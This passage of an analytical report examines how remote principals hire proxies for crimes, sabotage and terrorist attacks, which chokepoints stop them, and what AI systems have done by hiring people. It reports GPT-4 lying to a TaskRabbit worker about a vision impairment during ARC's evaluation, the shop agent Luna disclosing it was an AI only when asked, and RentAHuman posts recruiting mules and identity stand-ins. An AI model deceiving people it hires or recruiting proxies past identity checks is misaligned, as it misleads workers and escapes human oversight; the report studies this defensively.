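| 2 | 10 | 3% | 40% | 2% |
| 3 | 15 | 12% | 54% | 6% |
| 5 | 25 | 40% | 72% | 11% |
| 10 | 50 | 87% | 92% | 7% |

Hiring five people per step instead of one raises the chance of success from almost nothing to 40 percent, but it also makes exposure likely. The chance of succeeding without exposure peaks at a little over 11 percent, with six people per step, and falls as more are hired.

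Using more reliable people helps much more than adding people. With one person per step who succeeds 90 percent of the time, roughly the rate for a trusted local, the project succeeds 59 percent of the time and has only a 23 percent chance of exposure. Cutting the number of steps also helps a great deal. A project with one step and five ordinary recruits succeeds 83 percent of the time, with the same 23 percent chance of exposure.

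A principal can hire people one at a time and replace each only if they fail. With a limit of five people per step, the chance of success is still 40 percent, but the chance of exposure falls to about 50 percent and the chance of succeeding without exposure doubles to 22 percent. This works only if the principal can quickly tell that someone has failed and the job can wait, as the Russian parcel plot could when its courier got lost.

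### Where the model goes wrong

The exposure formula treats one arrest as the end of the project. This is too pessimistic when a principal's recruits know nothing about each other. A Hydra drug shop could easily replace an arrested courier, so *q* added to its running costs, and the success formula mattered more.

Exposure also stops an operation only if it comes early. Police arrested Earl three weeks after the warehouse burned. If Wagner had wanted only that one fire, the arrest would have come too late to matter. The last column of the table therefore understates what a principal can achieve if it doesn't care what happens to its proxies afterwards.

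The success formula probably overestimates the chance of success. It assumes that recruits fail independently, but five people with the same wrong address will all go to the wrong place. If the people hired for a step always succeed or fail together, hiring five is no better than hiring one, and the project's chance of success is back to 0.2 percent. A failed attempt can also hurt the next recruit's chances, for example by bringing in a guard.

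### Islamic State's remote coaches

The Islamic State's campaign against the West allows a partial test, because most of its recruits were believers who did not need to be paid. At first the group could send trained fighters home to carry out attacks. As Turkey's border became harder to cross, it relied more on *virtual planners*, members who used messaging apps to find sympathisers abroad, choose targets and give technical advice. *"Virtual Planners" in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (2018) found that the planners' attacks in Europe and the United States were less successful than those of returning fighters.

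Some planners had ties to the places they targeted. According to War on the Rocks, a security website, the group gave planners regions that matched their nationality and language, so some could call on old contacts. Neil Prakash, an Australian planner, was in regular contact with the leaders of a cell that planned to attack an Anzac Day commemoration in 2015. Both he and the plotters had links to the same Islamic centre in Melbourne, which makes the case closer to level 2 than level 1, but police still stopped the plot.

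*Islamic State-Khorasan Province's Virtual Planning* (Dass, 2024) reports that at least 16 of the 38 plots in Europe linked to Islamic State between January 2014 and October 2016 involved online instruction. It also examines 57 virtually directed plots from 2014 to 2020 and finds that 89 percent failed, so about six succeeded. By comparison, *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (2023) implies that about 42 percent of all jihadi plots in Western Europe became attacks. The datasets cover different years and countries, and a launched attack isn't always successful, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

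Most of the successes used simple methods such as knives and vehicles. In April 2017 Rakhmat Akilov, guided by two planners through messaging apps, drove a hijacked truck into shoppers in Stockholm and killed five people. He already knew how to drive, but nobody had been there to check the bomb he also had in the truck, and it failed to detonate properly.

Islamic State coaches spent 17 months trying to get a small group in India to carry out an attack, but supplied only two rusty pistols and 20 unusable bullets before the police stepped in. In Australia in 2017, the Islamic State sent bomb parts to the brothers of one of its commanders, and the brothers planned to put a bomb on an airliner. According to Lebanon's interior minister, they gave up at the airport because their luggage was over the airline's weight limit. The brothers were family, so trust was not the problem, but their handlers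 had overlooked the weight limit.

The coaches were also poor at spotting police, who could pose as the eager accomplices that coaches were looking for online. Emanuel Lutchman, a 25-year-old in Rochester, New York, planned a machete attack for New Year's Eve in 2015 with three supposed accomplices, all of whom were working for the FBI. They gave him $40 for supplies because he had no money. Another coach introduced an American recruit to a helper who was an FBI informant. In five of seven coached plots in the United States in 2015 and 2016, FBI informants or agents were in touch with the plotters.

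Contact with the Islamic State may have made attackers easier to stop. *Addressing the Threat of Homegrown Violent Extremists Sympathetic to the Islamic State* (Cragin, 2019) counted 455 attempted attacks over five years. The authorities stopped 69 percent of the attacks organised by plotters overseas and 58 percent of those by homegrown sympathisers. This is only suggestive, because many sympathisers also had online contacts, and some overseas plotters sent people in person. The plotters may also have chosen harder targets.

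### Did meeting in person make attackers deadlier?

*Offline Versus Online Radicalisation* (Hamid and Ariza, 2022) studied 439 people involved in 245 jihadist attacks and plots in eight Western countries from 2014 to 2020. Among those radicalised mostly by people they knew offline, 29 percent completed an attack, compared with 12 percent of those radicalised mostly online. The first group killed 370 people and the second killed seven. The first group was about three times as large, so it killed about 17 times as many people per member.

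These figures do not measure coaching directly, because Hamid and Ariza recorded where people were radicalised, and someone radicalised by a brother could still have taken orders over Telegram. A few attacks, such as those in Paris in 2015 and Nice in 2016, also account for many of the deaths.

The evidence on training in person is weaker. Foreign fighters, most of whom had joined the group in Syria or Iraq, completed attacks at almost the same rate as everyone else, 29 percent against 28. Long training seems to have helped. The success rate was probably 20 percent for people who trained for less than a month and 44 percent for those who trained for more than a year. Hamid and Ariza give these rates as 25 and 80 percent, but they also say that 56 percent of the second group were caught, so their figures are probably ratios of completed to thwarted attacks. Fewer than 30 people in the data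 had trained for over a year, so a few successful cells could account for much of the difference.

The same data allow a rough check of the exposure formula. Among people radicalised offline, 60 percent of those who acted alone completed an attack, compared with 19 percent of those in groups, which averaged about 3.4 people. If each member independently had a lone attacker's 40 percent chance of ruining the plot, a group would succeed 0.6^3.4 of the time, or about 18 percent. The close match may be luck, since groups also attempt harder attacks. For people radicalised online, the formula predicts that less than 1 percent of those in groups would succeed. The actual figure was 5 percent, but that is only about two people.

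Remote direction has not obviously improved since then. *The Islamic State's Khorasan Province* (Krause, 2025) examined seven plots in Europe between 2020 and 2024 linked to the group's Afghan branch, which mostly guided its recruits remotely. None succeeded. The same branch is the main suspect in the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, which killed more than 130 people. One attacker said in an interrogation video that a preacher on Telegram had offered him money, although a statement made in Russian custody proves little. Dass reports that the attackers apparently had links to a network in Dagestan, where Russian forces found explosives and other weapons. If so, the attack was level 2 and is weak evidence of what the messages alone could have achieved.

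### Ten balloons in under nine hours

Strangers can also do very well. In December 2009 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, placed ten red weather balloons around the United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to report all their locations. *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) describes how a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won in under nine hours by recruiting people over the internet. The team didn't need a trusted local near any balloon, so it worked at level 1.

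The team promised to share the prize if it won. According to *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016), the person who found a balloon would get $2,000, and each recruiter up the chain would get half as much as the person they had recruited. If Alice recruits Bob, Bob recruits Carol, and Carol recruits Dave, who finds a balloon, Dave gets $2,000, Carol $1,000, Bob $500 and Alice $250. However long the chain is, the payments add up to less than $4,000 per balloon, so the prize always covers them.

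Telling a friend about the hunt creates a rival when the prize is an ordinary one, but under MIT's *recursive* scheme it costs nothing and may earn you money. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (2019) explains that a normal referral bonus only makes it worth telling people who might do the task themselves, while a recursive reward also makes it worth telling people who will just pass the message on. These can include distant acquaintances, who are more likely to know someone in another state.

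The task also suited strangers unusually well. Finders only had to see a balloon and report its position, which took no skill and no cooperation with other finders. The team could check reports against each other, and a false one wasted time but didn't ruin the search. People had little reason to doubt that a well-known university would pay. Even so, a good crowd can still fail. *Impossible by Conventional Means* (2020), a ten-year retrospective on the contest, cites a similar DARPA hunt for printed codes in 2012 that nobody won.

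Above all, the search was lawful, so the team could tell everyone about it. If 5,000 people hear about the search and each has a one in a thousand chance of finding a given balloon, the chance that together they find all ten is about 93 percent. If the task were a crime that one person in a thousand would report to the police, telling 5,000 people would carry an over 99 percent chance of at least one report.

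Criminals do pay for introductions. The schoolboy who found someone to kill Yevgenia Shishkina reportedly kept 40 percent of the fee. But a recursive scheme like MIT's, which pays everyone in the chain, needs a record of who recruited whom. MIT could keep that record openly, but in a criminal case the police could use it to identify the whole network.

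## What has stopped remote actors?

Many remote operations fail because of the people hired for them, and others because someone stops them. Banks and police can most easily stop an operation at a *chokepoint*, a step that many operations must pass through and that defenders can watch or close. Some measures, such as blocking a payment, prevent the act itself. An arrest afterwards punishes the proxy but protects nobody unless it disrupts or deters the next attack. This seriously limits the value of arrests against remote principals, who often don't mind losing a proxy.

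Researchers have measured what happened to sellers who lost their bank accounts and to dark-web markets that closed. For most other countermeasures, the only evidence is arrest counts and individual cases.

### Closing the bank accounts of spam sellers

Around 2010, much junk email advertised counterfeit medicines, software and watches. The senders usually worked on commission for companies that ran the online shops and took customers' card payments. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked 40 of these companies' sales programs over two years by buying from them. A 2011 study by the same group found that three banks handled payments for the shops advertised in more than 95 percent of the spam it examined.

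Banks made a good chokepoint because sellers could not easily replace them. A seller who lost a web address could get another within minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank could take weeks because many banks refused such risky customers. Those that accepted them commonly held back 10 percent of each seller's sales for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A seller who lost the account would probably also lose this money, which could exceed $1 million in many cases.

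To close a seller's account, the owner of a counterfeited brand first bought something from the shop for a few tens of dollars to find out which bank took the payment. The owner then complained to Visa or Mastercard, which could fine the bank or stop it from handling card payments for shops. All but a handful of these accounts disappeared within 30 days.

This worked best against counterfeit software. One large software maker complained about all the sellers and each new account they opened. In late 2011 a user of a Russian-language forum wrote that every company in the business had closed, though at least two survived by switching to counterfeits of other brands, which left the software maker with no grounds for a complaint.

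The measured effect was smaller. Complaints mostly forced sellers to change banks, which was expensive but rarely stopped them from selling. McCoy and colleagues compared 48 accounts that disappeared after a complaint with 185 that disappeared without one. After a complaint, 69 percent of sellers moved to a different bank, compared with 45 percent of the others, but only 21 percent stopped taking payments altogether, compared with 18 percent. Among sellers of medicines, the share who stopped was lower after a complaint, at 13 percent against 18, although the numbers are small. The comparison may understate the effect, because the 185 other accounts had also closed, some of them during a banking crisis in the Baltic states.

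Sellers found other ways to keep taking payments. Many disguised medicine sales as sales of cosmetics or groceries, and one software seller ran its payments through a Spanish car rental agency. Others tried to keep investigators out by asking new customers for identity documents, but this also put off real customers. At one company, an advertiser complained that only about 10 percent of orders still went through. Payment firms serving such sellers later shared blacklists and built systems to filter out test purchases, according to McCoy's talk *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*.

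### What has changed about payment since 2012

Some of the spam sellers tried Bitcoin when they could no longer take card payments, without success. Criminals have since become much better at using cryptocurrency. A scammer who can persuade a victim to pay this way no longer needs a bank that accepts risky merchants.

Scammers also persuade victims to make ordinary bank transfers. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most of these victims, up to £85,000 each, which gives the banks a reason to look harder for scams. The consumer organisation Which? reports that banks reimbursed 89 percent of eligible losses up to December 2025, but that losses rose by 19 percent in 2025, to about £576 million. Losses might have risen faster without the rule.

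The US Federal Trade Commission has been suing payment processors that serve scammers for more than two decades. Commissioners Ferguson and Meador note that foreign scammers are especially hard to stop when American accomplices give them access to the financial system. Scammers evidently still need this access, since regulators keep finding firms that sell it.

Payment controls, such as closing accounts, do more to stop a principal from earning money than from paying proxies with money it already has. A spam seller has to collect money from thousands of ordinary people, most of whom will pay only by familiar methods. A principal who hires a few proxies sends small sums to people who may accept whatever form of payment is offered. Many of the saboteurs who travelled across Europe for Russia, for example, received only a few hundred euros, and transfers this small are hard to pick out among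 ordinary payments.

### Has the supply of money mules fallen?

Since 2016, Europol has coordinated the European Money Mule Action (EMMA), in which banks report suspicious accounts and police investigate the people behind them. In one week of November 2017, police identified 766 mules, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Euro Police Arrest Over 100 Money Mules*. Later rounds lasted months. The Paypers' *Europol and law enforcement authorities join forces to uncover money mules* (2020) gives the results for 2020, and Europol's *European Money Mule Action leads to 1 803 arrests* (2021) gives those for 2021. The European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* covers 2023, and the federation also published the totals for 2022.

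| Year | Mules identified | Recruiters or organisers identified | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 766 | 59 | 159 |
| 2020 | 4,031 | 227 | 422 |
| 2021 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 |
| 2022 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 |
| 2023 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 |

Europol does not seem to have published totals for any later round.

Police identified 41 percent fewer mules in 2023 than in 2021, even though the number of participating banks and financial institutions rose from about 400 to more than 2,800. There may have been fewer mules to find, but the two rounds covered different months, and the institutions that joined may have been small. The count also depends on how hard police look, so it cannot show how many people are available for hire.

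The sums suggest that EMMA reaches only a small part of the trade. In 2021 banks reported 7,000 fraudulent transactions and prevented an estimated €67.5 million in losses, or about €9,600 per transaction. That is close to the $10,000 that Krebs thought a mule was worth in 2010. In 2023 the estimate was €32 million, according to AEB's *More than 2,800 banks and financial institutions take part* (2023). The larger 2021 figure is about a tenth of what British victims alone lost through bank transfers in 2025.

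British data on money mules show no consistent trend. Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* reports that mule filings to the national fraud database fell by 17 percent in the first half of 2025. A year later, Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* reported a 69 percent rise, to more than 13,000 cases in six months. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes part of the rise to better detection and a new filing category.

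Cifas, which runs the database, recorded over 22,000 cases under the new category in 2025. If it counted mules the same way throughout, there were about 7,700 cases in the first half of that year and at least 14,000 in the second. The 13,000 cases in early 2026 would then be a slight decline from the previous six months. The jump may therefore reflect a change in how banks file cases more than a rise in the number of people working as mules.

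None of these figures shows a lasting fall in supply, and recruiters are still finding people. Latvian police arrested 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October 2026. One of them, a man born in 1959, said he had taken a job at a foreign company and had never met his employer. Daily Baltic's *Police arrest 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October* (2026) reports that he collected cash from victims and took some of it abroad, following instructions sent by phone or through messaging apps.

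Banks also have little time to act. More than half of the money that enters British mule accounts leaves within an hour, according to a RUSI analysis described by Payments Industry Intelligence. But Lloyds, a large British bank, found that a fifth of the money it tracked went through one digital finance firm. If weak points like this are typical, better checks at a few companies might achieve more than arresting thousands of mules, much as pressure on a few banks hurt the spam sellers.

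### Do closed markets and channels come back?

Total sales on dark-web markets have usually recovered after closures. *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (Soska and Christin, 2015) tracked 16 markets between 2013 and 2015, when the police closed Silk Road and its successor, and the operators of other markets ran off with their customers' money. Total sales recovered each time, and were typically between $300,000 and $500,000 a day. Many sellers had accounts on more than one market, so they could keep selling when one closed.

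*Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (ElBahrawy et al., 2020) uses Bitcoin records to study 24 unexpected market closures. Most users who moved chose a single surviving market, usually the one with the most trade, and their trading soon recovered. Nobody has to organise the move, because buyers and sellers can guess where the others will go.

Hydra's closure had a longer-lasting effect, perhaps because no rival was nearly as large. The guarantee market Xinbi grew after losing its Telegram channels, probably because its largest competitor had collapsed.

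Closing many criminal websites at once seems to work better than closing one. *Booting the Booters* (Collier et al., 2019) studied websites that knock other sites offline for a fee. Closing a single provider reduced attacks only briefly, but after the FBI closed several at once and made arrests in December 2018, attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Court cases had no consistent effect, even when widely publicized. When British police bought search advertisements warning that these services were illegal, attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on American targets continued to rise. These attacks don't require a physical proxy, but the customers, like many proxies, are often young people who may not take the legal risk seriously.

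Recruitment advertisements might be easier to suppress than drug markets, because a buyer whose market closes will look for another, while a teenager who would respond to an offer of money for a shooting may never go looking for one. When a large channel like Wagner's is removed, a new one would also take time to rebuild its audience. But nobody seems to have measured how many attacks are prevented when a platform removes such offers.

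Police need the platforms' help to do this. *Europol GRIMM taskforce nets 280 arrests as 'violence for hire' spreads* (Blackburn, 2026) reports that police have met with Google, Meta, TikTok and Snapchat about recruitment. Theodor Smedius, a Swedish police superintendent, welcomed the meetings but said other platforms "still won't come to the table". Recruiters can move to those platforms, although they may reach fewer children there.

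### Identity checks and controls on materials

Identity checks create much of the demand for proxies, from money mules to the Americans who stand in for North Korean IT workers. Remote actors usually get around a check by hiring a real person who can pass it, which exposes them to the risks of relying on a stranger.

Criminals also force or trick people into passing checks for them. In the 2023 round of EMMA, investigators in one EU country found criminals coercing Ukrainian refugees into opening bank accounts. Other criminals posed as bank officials and visited elderly people to copy their documents and collect signatures. The European Banking Federation also described criminals using AI to create fake identities that could pass online checks. If such fakes work reliably, a principal could open accounts without a mule, and the checks that now force remote actors to recruit people would become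 much weaker. Cifas recorded nearly 130,000 cases of identity fraud in Britain in the first half of 2026, up 9 percent, but most involved real people's details.

Controls on weapons and explosives have a similar effect on violence. They matter more when a principal wants a shooting or a bombing, because they don't prevent arson with a can of petrol or an attack with a knife or a truck. Most of the successful attacks that Islamic State directed by message used simple methods.

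The number of attacks these controls prevent is hard to estimate, because plots that end for lack of a gun rarely leave a record. Controls can also fail, as they have against the Swedish gangs' smuggled weapons. A principal without such a supply would have to find a seller and trust another stranger to collect the weapon, which adds steps and risks of exposure.

### Warnings from the people approached

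Someone who receives an offer can stop an operation before it does any harm, as the Tesla employee did by telling the company about Egor Kriuchkov. That person's employer doesn't need to know who is behind the offer.

Police can make this worse for the principal by posing as willing recruits or accomplices, as the FBI did in several Islamic State plots. A principal who knows this has reason to distrust every eager reply, but screening more carefully takes time and puts off some genuine applicants. The spam sellers had the same difficulty telling investigators from customers.

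The law can encourage people to come forward by punishing those who stay silent, as it punished Ashton Evans in the Leyton case. But unwitting proxies, such as the Uber driver in Ohio, don't know there is anything to report. Reports are also much less likely when a gang advertises to people who already want to join it.

### Detective work after the event

A remote actor may leave only an account name, but the person they hire has to travel to the scene, where there are cameras and witnesses, and sometimes leaves evidence such as a dropped knife. Detective work can therefore succeed even when the remote actor is out of reach, as it did in Leyton.

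Detective work usually comes too late to prevent the act under investigation. It mainly benefits later targets, such as the Mayfair businesses in Earl's next plan. It can therefore be preventive when a principal needs many jobs done, or one difficult job that takes months to prepare.

Police can usually find a proxy who lives near the target more easily than one who leaves the country straight afterwards, as the Polish railway saboteurs did. But someone who crosses a border for a day needs money, documents and a reason to be there, which police can also check.

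### Who gets arrested

Europol launched its GRIMM taskforce in April 2025 to help police from 11 countries pursue violence-as-a-service. Police arrested 193 people in the taskforce's first six months. TechRadar's *Europol cracks down on violence-as-a-service network* breaks down the arrests by role.

| Role | Arrests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 84 | 44% |
| Perpetrators | 63 | 33% |
| Enablers | 40 | 21% |
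| Instigators | 6 | 3% |

According to Slashdot's *193 Cybercrims Arrested, Accused of Plotting 'Violence-As-a-Service'*, the 63 perpetrators include people who were still planning an attack, so some of these arrests prevented violence.

The small number of instigators arrested does not prove that police are worse at catching them, because one instigator can order many attacks. If each instigator orders ten attacks and every attack has a different perpetrator, police who catch the same share of both groups will arrest ten perpetrators for every instigator, which is roughly the ratio GRIMM achieved. Even then, instigators have a large advantage, because each gets ten attacks for the same risk that a perpetrator takes for one.

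Arresting perpetrators does little to change this as long as others are willing to take their place. Recruiters may be harder to replace, because they know whom to approach and each can find people for several attacks. The arrests of 84 recruiters could therefore matter even though only six instigators were arrested. But "recruiter" covers both professional middlemen and people like the Russian schoolboy who allegedly found one gunman for a share of the fee, so the effect depends on how many of the 84 were professionals.

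GRIMM's total had reached 280 arrests by the end of its first year, and it had identified more than 1,400 people, Blackburn reports. That leaves 87 arrests for the second six months, fewer than half as many as in the first. Police may have started with the easiest cases. The taskforce had also said it would focus more on enablers and the people who run the services, and they take longer to find.

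In August and September 2026, police arrested five more suspected organisers and recruiters in Spain, Morocco and France, according to Albanian Daily News' *Ordering Violence from Abroad* (2026). Europol had classed four of them as high-value targets. One, a 21-year-old Swede living in Tangier, allegedly helped to lead the Foxtrot network.

Spanish police arrested another 21-year-old Swede in Sitges, who is suspected of involvement in about 20 serious offences. He allegedly supplied young recruits with guns and explosives and taught them how to use them. If he did this in person, he was less remote than instigators abroad are usually assumed to be, and probably easier to find.

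Living abroad protects organisers only if the host country won't arrest them or hand them over. In October 2026, authorities from nine countries shut down KillSec, a ransomware group responsible for almost 1,000 attacks, and identified a 16-year-old as its main operator, according to Eurojust's *Teenagers suspected of leading ransomware group arrested during international operation*. Eurojust also reported that in the 2025 Romanian mule case, police arrested seven suspects in Britain and Romanian authorities took preventive measures against 13 more. By contrast, nobody has arrested the people behind Privet Bot, and Russia does not intend to hand them over.

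It is too early to credit GRIMM with reducing violence. Shootings in Sweden had begun to fall before the taskforce started in April 2025, and bombings rose during its first months.

### When closing one route opens another

Stopping one method sometimes pushes an opponent toward another. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, said in an October 2024 speech that European countries had expelled more than 750 Russian diplomats, most of them spies, after the invasion of Ukraine. The expulsions helped push Moscow toward hired proxies, so the attacks in Leyton and elsewhere were partly a side effect of a successful defence.

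McCallum thought Britain had still gained from the change, because the proxies were less professional and had no diplomatic immunity. All of the Leyton crew are in prison, which supports his view. But the change may have put the public at more risk, because a 20-year-old drug dealer who wants to impress Wagner might set fire to a warehouse beside a block of flats, which an embassy officer under surveillance is unlikely to do. Russia then began to use more trained saboteurs, which suggests that a switch to amateurs need not be permanent.

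Swedish gangs have similarly adapted to the law by hiring children whom courts cannot jail. If Sweden lowers the age of criminal responsibility to 13 for serious crimes, recruiters may turn to 12-year-olds, who would probably be even less capable. That would hinder the gangs, but it would also draw younger children into crime.

A chokepoint can be worth closing even if actors switch to another method, since the replacement is often slower, more expensive or less reliable. But a fall in one method should be checked against a rise in others. The table compares the chokepoints on the evidence so far. Its last column shows whether a measure still works if the principal can't be arrested, for example because a state protects them.

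| Chokepoint | Evidence of effect | Main way round it | Does it depend on an arrestable principal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment accounts | Fairly strong for sellers who need card payments, weak for principals who only pay proxies | Other banks, disguised sales, cryptocurrency | No |
| Money mules | Thousands of arrests, but no clear fall in supply | New recruits and faster transfers | No |
| Markets and recruitment channels | Strong evidence that most markets recover, little evidence on recruitment advertisements | Surviving markets and new channels | No, though arrests alongside closures may help |
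| Identity checks | Indirect: principals pay real people to pass them | Hired, coerced or invented identities | No |
| Weapons and explosives | Indirect: remote plots often use simple methods | Smuggled stocks or simpler attacks | No |
| Reports by people approached | Strong in individual cases, unknown overall | Unwitting proxies or sympathetic recruits | No |
| Physical investigation | Strong against local proxies and repeat operations, weaker against travellers | Replacing proxies or sending them across borders | No |
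| Arrest of organisers | Can end a group's work, but the effect on total violence is unclear | Living in a country that won't cooperate | Yes |

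## What have AI systems done through hired people so far?

AI systems have already hired people, mostly for small, lawful jobs. In the best-documented cases, a company or research group set up the job as a test and supplied what the AI could not get itself, such as a lease or a bank account. To get these things, an AI acting alone would have to pass the same identity checks and payment controls that hold back human principals.

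### The worker who solved a puzzle for GPT-4

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested whether the model could act independently. In one test, GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote, in reasoning meant for the researchers, that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

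The brief account in OpenAI's technical report makes GPT-4 sound more independent than it was. The model could not use a web browser, so a researcher operated one for it. According to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who examined ARC's account in 2023, a researcher also suggested using TaskRabbit. GPT-4 wrote the messages, including the lie. Of the six steps of a proxy operation, it clearly carried out only one, instructing the worker.

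The test did show that a stranger would do a small job for a language model and accept a weak excuse. AI agents can now browse websites and fill in forms without a researcher's help, so the humans in later cases mostly helped in other ways.

### Jobs for humans on RentAHuman

RentAHuman, the marketplace where AI agents can hire people, opened in February 2026. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, by Pulak Mehta and Aryan Deshkumar, examined the 303 job posts publicly visible on 20 February. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the jobs paid less than $10.

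Ninety-nine of the posts, or 32.7 percent, came through channels meant for software rather than the website. One account posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. This is good evidence of automation, but it doesn't show that an AI decided to hire anyone, because a person can write a script or tell an AI agent exactly what to post. The share could also undercount posts by AI agents, since an agent can use the ordinary website. Workers had no way to tell whether an AI had posted a job, because the marketplace labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including all those that used the software channels.

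The posts that look most like the work of an AI were often strange. An account named Clawdia posted a request for someone to meet a man at the door of a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another, named Claude, offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with location data attached. A third offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining "I need a body". Mehta and Deshkumar describe the Barcelona post as a complete path from software to the physical world, but do not report that anyone delivered the drink.

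One system paid workers to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send in the result. Some of its posts told workers to send the result to an address that always refers to the computer it is opened on. Mehta and Deshkumar take this as a sign that software wrote the posts, which seems right. The address also suggests that nobody had checked whether the system worked, because workers who followed the instructions would have sent the result to their own computers.

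Very few of these jobs led to a hire. The 303 posts offered 12,049 places, because a single post can be for hundreds of workers. A table in the study puts the share of places filled at 0.8 percent, but the text reports 295 filled places, which would be 2.4 percent. The study also gives two totals for applications, 29,953 and 50,953. The lower one is probably correct, because it matches the sum of the figures for each channel. Whichever figures are correct, there were at least twice as many applications as places, and at least 97 percent of the places stayed empty.

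This looks like the opposite of the market for money mules, where thieves had plenty of stolen accounts but too few people. But applying is free, and a person who will follow an Instagram page for a dollar may not be willing to do anything more demanding. Only 14 of the posts required someone to be at a particular place.

Some posters may have got work done without hiring anyone. One of the researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application and paid nothing. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed, 35 had no filled places, and Mehta and Deshkumar think this kind of cheating explains many of them. Some posters may instead have lost interest and closed the job. If the researchers are right, the posters avoided paying for work, as the reshipping sites did when they dropped their mules before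 the first payday.

### What simple screening would have caught

Mehta and Deshkumar also looked for abuse and found eight posts asking for large numbers of new online accounts, some offering $12 to $15 per account. One of these posts attracted 87 applications. Another post offered $150 for a verified account on a financial platform, which they identify as typical money-mule recruitment. Four posts sought someone to stand in for another person at work. The most explicit offered $60 an hour to attend job interviews and daily meetings under a borrowed identity, much like the work North Korean IT workers hire Americans to do.

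The researchers then wrote seven simple screening rules to catch warning signs such as requests to create accounts or to continue the conversation on another app. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 posts (17.2 percent), and only one of those 52 was harmless. RentAHuman apparently had no such screening at the time.

The rules would probably do less well in practice, because the researchers wrote them after deciding which posts were abusive and then tested them on the same posts. Someone who knew the rules could also reword a post to avoid them. The number of abusive posts is uncertain too, since the study lists 35 in its breakdown by type but 51 in its test of the rules. Many of the posts the rules caught offered very low pay to a large number of people, which is not always a sign of fraud.

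Even so, an AI that hires through RentAHuman depends on a company that can read every post and hold back every payment. Most people who hire others remotely do not have to go through such a marketplace. Wagner's recruiters, for example, could advertise on a channel that Wagner controlled.

RentAHuman had reported 539,000 registered workers by the time of the study. Its home page now lists more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries, about 46 percent more. According to the page, the worker sends proof of the job and the poster then releases the payment. The page doesn't give the number of completed jobs, which would be much better evidence of what an AI can get done there, since a profile shows only that someone once signed up.

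### An AI that hired shop staff

The AI agent Luna has managed people for months. It runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that the startup Andon Labs opened in April 2026 to see how an AI would handle a real business. Luna uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model made by Anthropic. Andon Labs had earlier put AI agents in charge of vending machines, including one at Anthropic's offices. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit.

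Luna chose the stock, set the prices and commissioned a mural. It also advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who were curious about the project, because they had no retail experience. Two people took full-time jobs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

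Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. It explained that putting this in the advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Felix Johnson, one of those hired, told reporters that he had been wary because of AI scams in recruitment. "I mean, an AI hired me," he said, according to Moneywise. Johnson was the store lead by the time of Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), which describes staff like him greeting customers and restocking the shelves.

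This is the best evidence so far that an AI can find and hire people who will keep turning up for work. But Luna was offering an ordinary job in a real shop. Andon Labs is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay, so that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". An applicant who had doubts about Luna could look up the company, which nobody could do with the account that hired Roman Lavrynovych to start fires.

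### Seventeen late arrivals

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed a worker for the first time. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. According to Employment Practices Solutions' *What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), which summarises reporting by *Time*, the staff handbook had "disappeared" from the AI's working memory.

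Luna noticed the worker's lateness and gave warnings and extra training, but took no further action. Andon Labs then told it to search its records for its own rules and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said that a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

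Two months before, Petersson had told Fortune that the company's AI agents ran their businesses without a single human decision-maker. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post published under Luna's name, is more modest. It says Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and asks "the Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. According to The Next Web, every important decision has followed a human prompt. These accounts can all be partly true, since routine choices such as ordering greeting cards also count as decisions, but humans did much of the work in the dismissal.

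The six steps of a proxy operation show how Luna and the company divided the job.

| Step | Who did it at Andon Market |
|---|---|
| Get money | Andon Labs supplied it |
| Find people | Luna advertised and held interviews |
| Instruct them | Luna, mostly by phone and email |
| Check their work | Luna, until it lost its own rules and Andon Labs stepped in |
| Pay them | Andon Labs, as the legal employer |
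| Replace people who fail | Luna recommended a dismissal, and Andon Labs carried it out |

This is level 2 on the scale of remoteness, with Andon Labs as the trusted local. The company has the lease and the employment contracts, and it has people in the city who can fix Luna's mistakes.

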